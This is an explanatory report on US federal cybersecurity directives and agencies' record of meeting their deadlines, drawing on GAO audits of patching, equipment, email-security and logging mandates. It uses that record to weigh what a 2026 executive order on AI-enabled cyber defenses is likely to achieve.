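# What Federal Cybersecurity Compliance Records Predict About Rapid Adoption of AI Defenses

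## Who orders federal agencies to improve security, and what the 2026 AI order says

Each civilian agency of the US government runs its own computer networks and is responsible for their security. Since 2015 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has also sent these agencies compulsory orders to patch a flaw, remove a product or secure their most important systems, usually by a fixed date. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs DHS to use such orders to speed up the defense of civilian networks. It also directs DHS to widen access to security tools that use artificial intelligence. DHS's authority to issue compulsory orders dates from 2014, and auditors have recorded how agencies respond to them.

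### The law and the overseers

Congress set up this system in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). Under the act, as codified in the U.S. Code (2024), the head of each agency must protect its information and systems in proportion to the harm a breach would do. The agency head must also comply with DHS's directives. The agency head delegates the daily work to a chief information officer, who appoints a senior security officer. Each agency must test its security controls at least once a year, train its staff, and have a process for fixing the weaknesses it finds.

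The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that also handles the President's budget, writes government-wide security policy and holds agencies to it. When Congress was considering FISMA, a Senate committee noted that OMB would continue to enforce that policy through its budget powers, according to *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO audits agencies for Congress, and FISMA requires it to report periodically on security across the government.

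DHS administers the policy for civilian agencies through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which writes the directives and scans the parts of agency networks that face the internet. Under FISMA, DHS may also hunt for threats inside those networks without asking the agency first, and it can install and run security technology there if the agency asks. Each year, an inspector general (IG), the independent auditor inside the agency, either conducts an independent evaluation or picks an outside auditor to do it. The evaluator must test security practices on a representative subset of the agency's systems.

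The yearly evaluation covers an agency's security program as a whole, and FISMA does not require the inspector general to check whether the agency carried out a particular directive. DHS oversees the directives it writes, so how thoroughly anyone checks each one depends a good deal on what CISA can see and how many people it can spare.

CISA's authority is also limited to the civilian side of government. At the time of GAO's audit, CISA tracked the compliance of 99 agencies, from the Treasury to the Marine Mammal Commission. FISMA exempts "national security systems" from DHS's directives, meaning systems that serve intelligence work, military command or weapons, or that hold classified information. It also exempts certain other systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

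### Directives, emergency directives and memoranda

The U.S. Code defines a binding operational directive (BOD) as a "compulsory direction to an agency" meant to protect federal systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. DHS must keep its directives consistent with OMB's policies, and OMB's director may revise or repeal any that are not. DHS must also consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) so that directives do not contradict the technical standards NIST writes for the government. CISA's public list, *Cybersecurity Directives*, has thirteen BODs from May 2015 to December 2024. Some address one urgent defect, while others require a lasting change in how agencies work, such as the December 2024 directive on secure practices for cloud services. A more recent example is BOD 26-04 (CISA, 2026), issued on June 10, 2026, which requires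 agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly while deferring lower-risk ones.

An emergency directive (ED) is faster and narrower. Congress added this power in 2015 for use when a threat, vulnerability or incident poses a substantial danger to an agency's security. DHS must state its reasons and the directive's duration, which must be as short as practicable. It must also use the least intrusive means that will secure the systems and immediately notify OMB and the affected agency heads. DHS issued the first ED in January 2019, after attackers tampered with the internet's address system, and CISA lists thirteen up to August 2025. Most concern a flaw in one product, such as Microsoft Exchange.

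An OMB memorandum comes from the White House and sets policy for the whole government. In June 2015, for example, OMB told agencies to serve all their public websites over HTTPS, which encrypts web connections. In October 2017, DHS repeated the requirement in a directive, gave agencies 120 days to comply, and tracked them with its own scans. A directive can therefore add operational follow-up to a requirement that a memorandum has already set.

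A president's order can also lead to an OMB memorandum. President Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order gave OMB 90 days from receiving expert recommendations to write requirements for event logging, which means keeping records that investigators can use to detect and reconstruct an attack. OMB responded with memorandum M-21-31, which set the agencies' deadlines. Executive Order 14409 follows the same pattern.

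### The life of a directive

GAO based its account of the process on a DHS document that was still a draft in January 2020. It has five steps.

1. **Choose a topic.** CISA staff start from some trigger, such as a scan result, an administration priority or a conversation with OMB or a private company. They research the risk and the possible fixes, and decide whether a directive is the right tool.
2. **Draft.** Staff write the directive along with a template on which agencies will track their progress. They may rehearse it with a few agencies. OMB, NIST and DHS's lawyers review the text before CISA's director signs it.
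3. **Distribute.** Within 24 hours of the signature, staff email and telephone every agency the directive covers. They may also give each agency a baseline evaluation of where it stands.
4. **Implement and report.** Agencies do the work and submit plans and status reports. A CISA team runs scans where it can, sends out scorecards, and tells its own leadership each month who has complied.
5. **Close.** DHS closes a directive once it has validated that every agency has finished. It can also close one that it has revoked, that Congress has written into law, or that needs amending.

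GAO found that CISA had not always followed its own drafting process. NIST officials told the auditors that CISA often contacted them only one or two weeks before a directive was due out, and then did not always use their technical comments. CISA replied that urgent threats sometimes force it to hurry. The two agencies had begun meeting regularly by the time of the audit. Still, a short deadline harms the drafting step first, because early consultation is the easiest thing to skip.

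The fourth step has little force. When an agency falls behind, CISA can escalate the matter to that agency's senior officials and leave them to resolve it. The process includes no fine. GAO counted 22 escalations to a chief information officer or higher since the first directive in 2015. An agency that cannot finish on time usually files a plan instead. BOD 16-02, a 2016 directive about vulnerable firewalls and other network equipment, gave agencies 45 days to report either a full repair or a detailed plan explaining what prevented one, followed by an update every 30 days. An agency could satisfy this reporting rule while the flaw stayed open.

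A closed directive also does not necessarily mean that agencies did the required work. TechRadar's *10 emergency directives retired as CISA declares them redundant* reports that CISA retired ten at once, explaining that agencies had carried them out or that a later directive, BOD 22-01, now covered the same flaws.

### Section 2 of Executive Order 14409

The order's official text is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register. Its second section sets out the defensive program in six clauses. The due dates below come from *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress.

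| Clause | Who must act | What they must do | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Committee on National Security Systems | Give priority to defending national security systems | July 2 |
| 2(b) | Secretary of War | Give priority to defending the department's own systems | July 2 |
| 2(c) | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Release BODs and other guidance on civilian cyber defense, AI-enabled tools and access to them | July 2 |
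| 2(d) | Secretary of the Treasury, with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the National Cyber Director | Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | July 2 |
| 2(e) | Director of OMB | Find out whether any grant program has money for developers of advanced AI that detects vulnerabilities | July 2 |
| 2(f) | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Widen the hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | August 1 |

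Clauses 2(a) and 2(b) are separate because FISMA does not give CISA authority over the systems they cover. (The administration adopted "Department of War" as a secondary name for the Defense Department in 2025.) Neither clause mentions AI. Each calls for "appropriate and expeditious action" but specifies no deliverable that would let an outsider check whether anyone had acted.

Clause 2(c) matters most for civilian agencies. Under it, CISA's directives and guidance are to speed up and prioritize the defense of civilian federal systems. They are also to set up or expand federal programs and services that enhance AI-enabled defensive tools, which are security products that use AI to find flaws, sort alerts or respond to attacks. Finally, they are to "facilitate access" to security tools and services, not only for federal agencies but also for state and local governments and for organizations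 that run critical infrastructure, including local utilities, community banks and rural hospitals. Where appropriate, this includes access to "covered frontier models", the order's term for AI models with advanced cyber capabilities.

The clearinghouse in 2(d) is to coordinate the search for software flaws so that teams do not interfere with one another. It is also to confirm the flaws they find and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

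The 30-day deadline in section 2 of the order applies to the officials named in clauses 2(a) to 2(e), most of whom have to issue something, set something up or look into something. The order does not require every federal agency to deploy AI defenses within that time. The Office of Personnel Management has 60 days for its hiring task in 2(f). The White House fact sheet that accompanied the signing, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), likewise described the directives as a way to "facilitate access" to AI-enabled tools. CISA could go further and issue a directive that compels agencies to install a tool by some date, but CISA would be setting that deadline, just as OMB set the logging deadlines.

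TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) described directives that civilian agencies must follow, then said these "include building out AI-powered defensive security tools and programs", so a reader could well conclude that each agency must do the building. EDUCAUSE Review's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) assigned the tasks to the right bodies but mentioned only "guidance" from CISA, leaving out the compulsory part. A second 30-day period adds to the confusion. Under section 3, AI developers may choose to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, but that period is unrelated to agencies' own defenses.

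Clause 2(c) has two limits. Binding operational directives apply only to federal agencies, so CISA can offer tools to a rural hospital or a state government but cannot use a directive to make them install anything. The order also does not define a covered frontier model. Section 3 leaves that to the director of the NSA, based on a classified benchmarking process due on August 1. CISA therefore had to release directives on access to these models a month before the government was due to decide which models were covered.

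Funding also limits the order. Under section 5(b), officials are to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning funds that Congress has already granted. The Congressional Research Service noted that this leaves unclear who will pay for the clearinghouse or for expanded services to states, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Section 5(c) rules out any enforceable right, so an outsider cannot sue under the order over a missed deadline.

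The 30-day deadline in clause 2(c) also covers only the first three steps of CISA's directive process, which are choosing topics, drafting and distributing. Implementation and closure come later, on whatever schedule the directives set, so CISA could have met the July 2 deadline before any agency changed its settings.

### What it means to comply

Claims about federal cybersecurity often confuse four different things. Suppose a city orders every landlord to install smoke alarms by the end of the month.

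Reported compliance means that an agency says it has met a requirement. The landlord sends back the city's form with the box ticked.

Verified compliance means that someone outside the agency's reporting chain has checked that the agency meets the requirement.

Paper compliance means that the record shows a requirement as met while the weakness it was meant to fix remains. For example, a city's file might list a building as meeting the alarm requirement even though the alarm on the third floor has no battery.

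Protection means that the defense stopped an attacker. A fire starts at night, the alarm wakes the tenants, and they get out.

The four categories overlap. An agency that complies only on paper can pass an inspection if the inspector confirms that security controls exist but never tests them, so "verified" is only as reliable as the check behind it. Even a control that works correctly does nothing against threats it wasn't designed to stop. A year without an attack proves very little about the controls, so protection is by far the hardest category to document. It requires a real attack or a realistic test, and someone who can explain why the attack failed.

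The smoke alarm example also applies to an AI tool that sorts security alerts. An agency can report that it has bought the tool, and an auditor can confirm that it is running on the systems the agency listed. But the tool can run for months while nobody acts on what it flags, or while the most exposed systems are missing from the list. It would protect the agency if its alert led staff to catch an intruder.

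A mandate to adopt AI defenses quickly would almost certainly produce reports, because the fourth step of every directive requires them. Whether it would produce the other three outcomes is an open question that can't be answered from executive orders and fact sheets. But agencies have worked under security orders with deadlines since May 2015, and the clearest cases are those in which DHS named a flaw and set a date for fixing it.

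## What agencies did when ordered to patch or fix something by a date

Agencies have mostly done the work that directives required, but often late. The delay depended largely on the kind of work. Agencies got quick at patching flaws on public web servers, which became routine within about a year. Work that involved replacing equipment, redesigning part of a network or getting a supplier to change its product ran months or years past the deadline. Clause 2(c) of Executive Order 14409 calls for both faster defense and new tools, so it could lead to directives that require either kind of work.

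Most of the evidence comes from an audit GAO published in February 2020. Of the eight directives DHS had issued by then, the auditors examined the five that still had requirements in effect in December 2018. They randomly selected 12 agencies from those that had spent more than $30 million on cybersecurity in fiscal year 2017. The 12 ranged from the Treasury and the Justice Department to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs dams and power plants. Each agency filled in a questionnaire based on the directives' requirements, and the auditors compared its answers with its plans and status reports. They also analyzed DHS's scan data for the whole civilian government.

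The spending threshold kept the smallest agencies out of the sample. GAO set it partly because bigger spenders might have the resources to act on its advice, so the 12 agencies probably did somewhat better than a typical agency. With only 12 in the sample, one agency more or less moves a result by about eight percentage points. The scan data cover many more agencies, but scans detect only what is visible from the internet. DHS relied on agencies' own reports for three of the five directives.

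One of the five, BOD 15-01, set a recurring task, because each weekly scan could find new flaws with new deadlines. The other four mainly called for a change that an agency could make once, such as removing a product or disabling an old form of encryption.

### Thirty days to close a critical flaw

BOD 15-01, issued in May 2015, covered systems that anyone could reach over the internet. DHS scanned them and sent each agency a weekly report. The agency then had 30 days to deal with any flaw rated critical, which usually means that an attacker can exploit it remotely and fairly easily, with no password or only a default one. An example is Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 that let outsiders pull user names and passwords out of unpatched systems. An agency that missed the deadline had to explain why, send DHS a plan and report on it monthly. No earlier rule had set agencies a deadline for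 patching critical flaws.

GAO obtained four years of DHS's results, counted from the day a scan first detected each flaw.

| Year under BOD 15-01 | Closed within 30 days | Median days to close | Average days to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 to May 2016 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
| May 2016 to May 2017 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
| May 2017 to May 2018 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| May 2018 to May 2019 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

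Over the four years, agencies closed about 2,500 of some 3,600 critical flaws on time, or 69 percent. The other 1,100 or so stayed open for more than 30 days on internet-facing systems.

In the first year, the median time to close a critical flaw was about 16 days, meaning agencies closed half of them within that time. The average was 53 days because some flaws stayed open for a very long time, which raises the average but barely affects the median. By the third year the median was 6 days and the average 13, so agencies had sped up on ordinary cases and had also become less likely to leave a flaw open for months. The 12 sampled agencies improved in much the same way. They closed about 61 percent of flaws on time in the first year and about 90 percent in the second, and one of them cut its average from about 60 days to about 17.

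In the fourth year, the share of flaws fixed on time fell to 61 percent and the average time to fix one rose to 34 days. DHS blamed the partial government shutdown of late 2018 and early 2019, which lasted 35 days and sent home many of the employees who do this work.

The shutdown must explain part of the drop, but rough arithmetic suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. Suppose that scans found flaws at an even rate through the year, and that every flaw whose 30 days overlapped with the shutdown was fixed late. Those would be the flaws found over 65 days (the 30 days before the shutdown and the 35 during it), or about 18 percent of the year's total. If agencies had fixed the rest on time at the previous year's rate of 85 percent, the overall share would have been about 70 percent. The real figure was nine points lower, even though it is harsh to assume that every overlapping flaw ran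 late, since agencies would normally have fixed most of the flaws found before the shutdown within a week or so. A backlog after employees came back could account for the difference, and so could a burst of new flaws at a bad time. GAO repeated DHS's explanation without testing it. Whatever the cause, the on-time share dropped almost to its first-year level while the rule stayed the same.

### Shorter deadlines after 2019

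DHS tightened the rule anyway in April 2019, when CISA's *BOD 19-02* replaced BOD 15-01. The new directive cut the time to fix critical flaws to 15 days and added a 30-day limit for flaws rated "high", the next level down. Deadlines now ran from when a scan first detected the flaw instead of from when the weekly report went out. From June 2019 CISA also emailed agencies within 24 hours of a detection. When an agency missed a deadline, CISA sent it a partly completed repair plan, and the agency had three working days to fill in what was holding up the repair, what it was doing in the meantime and when it expected to finish. The directive still covered only internet-accessible systems, so each agency's own policy governed critical flaws on its internal systems.

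The first results left out flaws that were still open. Matthew Hartman, a senior CISA official, told FedTech (2019) that the average time to fix "closed vulnerabilities" was already shorter than the new limits. But if an agency has ten critical flaws, fixes eight of them in ten days each and ignores the other two for a year, its average for closed flaws is ten days, which is within the limit, even though a fifth of its flaws remain.

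The share of flaws fixed on time is a better measure, and DHS published it as a performance goal. According to DHS's *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* (2019), agencies fixed 52 percent of critical and high flaws on time in fiscal year 2018, against a target of 80 percent. DHS lowered the target to 70 percent for 2019, and agencies reached 59 percent.

These figures look much worse than the 85 percent in the table above, though the periods overlap. The performance goal counted high-severity flaws as well as critical ones, and no directive set a deadline for high-severity flaws until April 2019. DHS also noted that BOD 15-01's time limits differed from the goal's. So agencies seem to have promptly fixed the flaws that a directive covered and been slower with the rest. That is some evidence that the directive made a difference, although the goal's stricter time limits must explain part of the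 gap.

Fiscal year 2020 is a cleaner test because BOD 19-02, which halved the time allowed for critical flaws and added a deadline for high-severity ones, was in force throughout. DHS's *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* (2021) reports that agencies fixed 75 percent of these flaws on their internet-facing systems on time, above the target of 70 percent. Performance slipped toward the end of the year, and in the final quarter agencies fixed 343 of 488 flaws on time, or about 70 percent.

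### The catalog of flaws that attackers use

In November 2021, CISA's *BOD 22-01* changed which flaws agencies should fix quickly by setting up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA made the change because a severity rating describes how much damage a flaw could do, not whether attackers are likely to use it. Attackers have used less than 4 percent of all publicly catalogued flaws, and some of the worst break-ins have combined several flaws with modest ratings.

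The default deadline is two weeks from listing, or six months if the flaw's public identification number dates from before 2021. The directive applies to all hardware and software on federal systems, including machines that an outside scan can't see. CISA grants no waivers. If an agency can't make the repair in time, it must isolate the machine or take it off its network, which is much stricter than the monthly progress reports of 2015. Like the earlier directives, though, BOD 22-01 carried no penalty for a missed deadline, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* noted in 2026.

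It is hard to find out how often agencies meet these deadlines. The fullest public account is *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, a 2023 blog post by three CISA officials, Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley. It reported that civilian agencies had fixed more than 12 million "findings" since November 2021. The catalog then listed about 1,000 flaws, so most of those findings must have been the same flaws on many machines. The percentage of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent. On average, agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on systems facing the internet.

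Goldstein gave a House hearing one more figure that year, according to The Record's *CISA: Agencies seeing steep decrease in known exploited vulnerabilities on federal networks*. Between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the attack surface that internet-accessible KEVs created at civilian agencies shrank by 79 percent, even though the catalog grew. (An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could try to get into a system.)

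These numbers are impressive, but they are all changes or comparisons, and none is the share of flaws that agencies fixed by the due date. A 72 percent fall could have taken the long-exposed share from 50 percent to 14 percent, or from 5 percent to 1.4 percent. The 45-day threshold is also about three times the two-week limit, so an agency could miss a deadline by a month without affecting the measure. Reports of the deadline itself vary. Goldstein and colleagues gave 15 days for internet-facing flaws and 25 for others, while The Record reported three weeks, and neither matches the text of the directive.

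State and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure can sign up for CISA's scans, though its directives don't bind them. The blog post reports that their long-exposed share also fell, by 31 percent. Since they could consult the same public list, the larger federal improvement suggests that the directives had an effect beyond that of publishing the list. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups may have started from very different levels and the outside organizations had volunteered. Publishing the list also seems to have a large effect on its own. In a later summary, CISA stated that organizations address listed flaws 3.5 times faster than unlisted ones, and it did not limit that claim to federal agencies.

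Even an agency that met every deadline would be exposed for a time. CISA lists a flaw only once it has reliable evidence that attackers have used it somewhere, so an agency's two weeks to patch begin after attacks have started. CISA found that 42 percent of the flaws attackers exploit were in use on the day they became public, and half were in use within two days. ExecutiveGov reported that CISA has since replaced both BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01 with BOD 26-04.

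### Old firewalls and Russian antivirus software

Agencies took far longer when DHS ordered repairs to network equipment. DHS issued BOD 16-02, the 45-day order on firewalls and similar equipment, in September 2016, after its analysts warned of hacking tools aimed at firewalls and certain Cisco devices. After six months, agencies had repaired or upgraded only about half of the affected devices. According to GAO, they reported finishing in October 2018, about two years late, having secured more than 11,000 devices.

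Five of the 12 sampled agencies reported completing the repairs by the deadline. Five others submitted plans and monthly updates, as the directive allowed, and finished between April 2017 and October 2018. The other two could not show the auditors that they had done everything required, although DHS had recorded the work as complete across the government. DHS's scans could not check the devices because they were inside agency networks.

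CISA officials told GAO that the work was delayed partly because many of the devices had reached the end of their supported life, so agencies had to replace them in large numbers. They said some devices did jobs that agencies couldn't interrupt, and others needed changes to their default settings. DHS had set the same 45-day deadline for patching devices and replacing them. That may be enough time to patch a modern firewall, but it is hardly enough to find the money for a new one, buy it and move live traffic onto it.

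By contrast, agencies quickly removed software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company best known for antivirus programs. DHS feared that the Russian government could use the software to get into federal systems. BOD 17-01, issued in September 2017, gave agencies 30 days to look for the company's products, 60 days to write a removal plan and 90 days to begin carrying it out. All 12 sampled agencies reported their search results on time. Ten had found nothing, and another removed the software before its plan was due. The last agency finished removing it on December 6, a week before the deadline to begin. By April 2018 every civilian agency had told DHS that it had no Kaspersky products or had removed them, and Congress had already written the ban into law.

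Several things made this directive easier to comply with. Most agencies had no Kaspersky software to remove, and the rest could delete it without buying new machines, though they might need a substitute. The directive also excluded Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products, so an agency could comply fully and still be running some of it.

### Nearly done and rarely finished

BOD 18-01, an October 2017 directive, repeated OMB's HTTPS rule for public websites. It also required agencies to switch off old encryption methods that attackers can break and to adopt DMARC, a published instruction to other mail servers on how to handle messages that falsely appear to come from the agency. The deadlines fell at 90 days, 120 days and one year. By the one-year deadline, every agency had to set DMARC to "reject", which blocks such forgeries before delivery.

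DHS's scans scored each internet domain (such as dhs.gov) against each requirement. GAO analyzed the scores of the 83 agencies that had usable data on three dates. By May 2019 the agencies had met each requirement on 83 to 99 percent of their domains, depending on the requirement. But few agencies complied fully. In March 2018, just after the 120-day deadline, 3 of the 83 had met every requirement then due on every domain. By October 2018, when the last deadline passed, 6 had done so. In May 2019 the count was still 6, because three more agencies had reached full compliance and three had dropped out of it.

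Both measures can be right. Suppose an agency has 20 domains, each with an independent 95 percent chance of passing. The chance that all 20 pass is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. An agency that does well on almost every domain would therefore fail the all-or-nothing test about 64 percent of the time.

Full compliance is much harder for larger agencies. One of the 12 sampled agencies had 2 email domains and 10 web hosts, while another had 262 email domains and 2,848 web hosts. If each of the 262 domains had a 95 percent chance of passing, the chance of all 262 passing would be about one in 700,000. Each domain would need about a 99.7 percent chance of passing for the agency to have a 50 percent chance of all 262 passing.

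Domains share servers, staff and suppliers, so their failures cluster. When failures cluster in a few agencies, more agencies get a perfect score than the simple calculation predicts, because it assumes that domains pass or fail independently. But an obstacle that many agencies share can keep all of them from full compliance at once. Under BOD 18-01, for example, some email suppliers would not let customers switch off an old cipher.

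The all-or-nothing test is a harsh way to judge this directive, because partial work gives partial protection. Setting DMARC to "reject" on one domain stops forgeries of that domain's address even if the agency's other domains aren't ready. Partial work helps less with flawed firewalls, because an attacker who gets through one can often move on to other machines. The three agencies that fell out of compliance also show that a "one-time" fix needs upkeep, since agencies keep adding websites and mail servers that have to meet the requirements too.

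### Reviews of the most important systems

BOD 18-02, issued in May 2018, covered "high value assets", meaning information and systems that an agency needs for its main mission or that would be especially valuable to an adversary. Agencies had to list these assets, let DHS test them, and fix any major or critical weakness within 30 days of DHS's report. An agency that couldn't meet that deadline had to send a plan signed by a senior official, with a completion date no more than a year away.

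In this case DHS had its own quota and fell well short of it. By October 2019 agencies had listed 851 high value assets, 212 of them in the top tier. Each top-tier asset needed two DHS-led reviews every three years. One looked for ways to break in, using methods such as scans and test phishing emails, and the other examined the system's design. DHS needed to do about 142 reviews a year, but it completed 61 in fiscal year 2018 and 73 in 2019. The program's manager told GAO that DHS lacked the resources to do them all. Outside assessors or the agencies themselves were to review the other 639 assets but couldn't start because DHS had not yet written the instructions.

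DHS found 196 major or critical weaknesses in the 134 reviews it did carry out. Agencies missed the 30-day limit on 160 of these, and in early October 2019 they still had 75 left to fix. DHS's own performance figures were slightly better, apparently because it counted differently. By its count, agencies fixed 32 percent within 30 days in 2018 and 30 percent in 2019, against targets of 68 and 45 percent.

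DHS said some agencies missed the 30-day limit because they chose to apply the recommended fix across their whole network. It approved of the wider fix but wanted agencies to protect the important system first. Other weaknesses could not be fixed in 30 days. One sampled agency had to redesign part of its network and expected that to take more than a year.

GAO criticized DHS's measure for making no allowance for agencies that had filed a proper plan. In 2020 DHS split the measure in two, one for configuration weaknesses, which agencies can often fix by changing settings, and one for structural weaknesses, which may take a long time to fix. DHS set a new goal that by September 2021 agencies would fix 75 percent of configuration weaknesses within 30 days.

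Agencies were far from that goal when DHS set it. In fiscal year 2020, according to DHS, they fixed 6 of 20 configuration weaknesses on time. Of 26 open structural weaknesses, 10 were on schedule. For the other 16, agencies had either missed the dates in an approved plan or sent no plan. The numbers are small, but they concern the government's most important systems, and the configuration weaknesses were supposed to be quick to fix. DHS's own part of the program later improved. By March 2021 it had merged the two kinds of review into one. It also added staff, and officials told GAO they now expected to review every top-tier asset every three years.

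### Why agencies ran late

Agencies reported similar obstacles to GAO for one directive after another. The most common were old equipment that would be expensive to upgrade or replace and a shortage of people with the right skills. Agencies particularly struggled with DMARC because it is complicated to set up, and CISA responded with webinars and with training through a nonprofit organization. In March 2019, DHS suggested that OMB look for unspent resources in agencies' budgets, provide extra money for carrying out directives, and help agencies train or hire specialists. OMB contacted the agencies that had named budget as an obstacle.

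These explanations come from the organizations that missed the deadlines, and a shortage of money is easy to claim. The supplier problem under BOD 18-01 is better documented. More than 50 agencies relied on email suppliers that gave them no way to turn off 3DES, an aging cipher that agencies had to disable by February 2018. DHS granted a temporary exception in September 2018. One supplier began to retire the cipher in February 2019 but gave no firm end date. In April 2019 the problem still affected 7 of the 12 sampled agencies.

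A few calls to the largest suppliers would probably have alerted DHS to this problem earlier. An agency can't comply with a requirement that its supplier's product doesn't support, yet the General Services Administration, which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, told GAO that CISA had not coordinated with it on supplier issues before issuing the directive.

Pressure on late agencies also increased slowly. Under the revised escalation procedure DHS set out in fiscal year 2020, CISA first contacts its usual counterpart at the agency a day or two after the missed deadline, and again five business days later. It contacts the agency's chief information security officer after another five business days, and the chief information officer ten business days after that. For a critical flaw with a 15-day limit, the chief information officer would hear from CISA when the flaw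 was about 45 days old. CISA reported that escalating helped it obtain paperwork and close findings faster.

### How much the directives helped

GAO concluded that the directives had "often" been effective in strengthening federal cybersecurity, even though agencies had missed time limits in four of the five it examined. That seems fair. In two years, agencies cut the median time to close a critical flaw from 16 days to 6, and DHS's scans confirmed the repairs. The firewall work was very late, but without the directive agencies might have left many of those 11,000 devices alone until they wore out.

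The audit's data can't show how much of the improvement came from the deadline itself. The auditors had no figures from before May 2015 and no comparison group of agencies that were free to ignore the directive, so the case for the deadline rests on the trend within the four years. DHS gave part of the credit to setting clear expectations and timelines. But under BOD 15-01 each agency also received a weekly report listing each flaw, the affected system and the remedy, and senior officials could see the results. A deadline without those reports might have achieved much less.

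## What agencies did when ordered to build a lasting capability

When an agency patches a flaw, its work on that flaw is over. Several orders since 2021 have instead told agencies to build something that must keep working long after the deadline, and agencies have found this much harder. The best-documented case is event logging, which records activity such as sign-ins and changed settings. Switching it on for one server takes a few minutes. To run it across a whole department, the department has to know which machines it has, pay to store the records, buy software licenses that include the records it wants, and have analysts who can search them. It also has to connect every new server and cloud service for as long as the system runs.

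### Four tiers in two years

In memorandum M-21-31, issued on August 27, 2021, OMB ordered agencies to build a lasting capability to log activity on their systems. The order came after foreign hackers broke into SolarWinds, whose network management software was common in the government. Federal News Network reported that OMB wanted agencies to see more clearly what happens before, during and after such an incident. The memorandum ranked types of log by how useful they are for detecting attacks and sorted agencies into four tiers, numbered 0 to 3. Each higher tier required more kinds of records, with rules for their format and how long to keep them.

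GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) reports how many of 23 civilian agencies were at each tier when the last deadline passed. The 23 include every cabinet department except Defense.

| Tier | What the agency had achieved | Due | Agencies in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Some or none of the requirements for the most critical logs | – | 17 |
| 1, basic | All requirements for the most critical logs | August 27, 2022 | 3 |
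| 2, intermediate | The same for logs of intermediate criticality | February 27, 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | All requirements for all logs | August 27, 2023 | 3 |

The Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration reached the top tier. The 17 agencies at tier 0 had missed a deadline from a year earlier. One of them was DHS, even though its component CISA was holding workshops to help other agencies with logging.

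The count of 17 agencies at tier 0 understates how much agencies had done, because the scoring was all or nothing across an agency's systems, like the count of fully compliant agencies under BOD 18-01. One official told GAO that the agency had met 98 percent of the tier 1 requirements and was still at tier 0. GAO gave no percentage for the other 16, so that agency may have been unusual. Agencies' forecasts suggest that many had a long way to go. Seven expected to reach tier 3 between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, and ten gave no date. One estimated that it would need more than nine years unless it got enough money for contractors.

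GAO recommended that 19 of the 20 late agencies finish the work. The inspector general at the twentieth, the US Agency for International Development, had just made the same recommendation. According to GAO, all 19 recommendations were still open in May 2026 because none of the agencies had supplied enough evidence to close them. Some may have done more than they documented. But GAO closed the audit's only other recommendation, which asked CISA to add detail to an incident response playbook. CISA could do that by revising a document, and it had finished by September 2024.

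### Why three agencies finished and twenty did not

Two of the three successful agencies had begun relevant work before OMB issued the memorandum. The Small Business Administration had started to streamline its security services. Agriculture had been combining its security operations centers, the offices where analysts watch for attacks, because of an OMB requirement from fiscal year 2018. The National Science Foundation credited close work with the supplier of its log analysis software, and a bigger license. These are the officials' own explanations, but they are specific and fit what the other agencies said they lacked. Small size alone doesn't explain their success, since Agriculture is a large department with offices all over the country.

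The other agencies complained to GAO most often about money and storage, with 17 citing each. Twelve mentioned gaps in their technology or old systems that were hard to adapt. Eight mentioned staffing, and one of these estimated it would have to triple the size of the responsible team.

Storage is a major obstacle. One agency was collecting more than 7 terabytes of logs a day and keeping them for a year, about 2,600 terabytes in total. To comply, it would have had to collect 70 terabytes a day, or more than 25,000 terabytes over a year. Another agency was already recording 13 billion events a day, about 150,000 every second. Analysts can't read that many events, so they depend on software to pick out the few that matter.

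The timing of M-21-31 made the money problem worse. Congress already had the President's budget request for fiscal year 2022 when OMB issued the memo, so the first regular budget in which agencies could request logging money was for fiscal year 2023, which began on October 1, 2022, five weeks after tier 1 was due. In the meantime, agencies could move money from other work or apply to the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal IT projects and had received an extra $1 billion from Congress in 2021. Still, officials told GAO that the two-year timeline made it hard to secure money for staff, licenses and tools.

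Some of the help also came late. CISA held a workshop on the requirements in September 2021 but didn't release guidance on which logs to prioritize until December 2022, more than three months after the first deadline. Help with licensing came even later, after the deadline for the top tier had passed. Federal News Network reported that CISA and Microsoft tested free advanced logging with a handful of agencies in 2024 and eventually offered it to all of them.

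### Endpoint software spread faster

Over the same two years, agencies did much better with endpoint detection and response (EDR), which is software that watches computers and servers for signs of attack and can act on them. President Biden's 2021 order also required EDR. OMB later set a target for agencies to report EDR on at least 80 percent of government-furnished equipment by the end of September 2023. By March 2023, all 23 agencies had chosen a product and begun to install it. By August, 16 of them had reported reaching 80 percent.

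EDR is a product that an agency can buy and install machine by machine, and each installation counts toward the target right away. Logging depends on many products the agency already has, including old ones that may record the wrong things or nothing at all. CISA also paid for much of the EDR work. It set aside $257 million of its 2021 pandemic relief money to help agencies with EDR and a related network monitoring program, and the President requested another $73 million in the 2023 budget to expand EDR. GAO described no comparable fund for logging.

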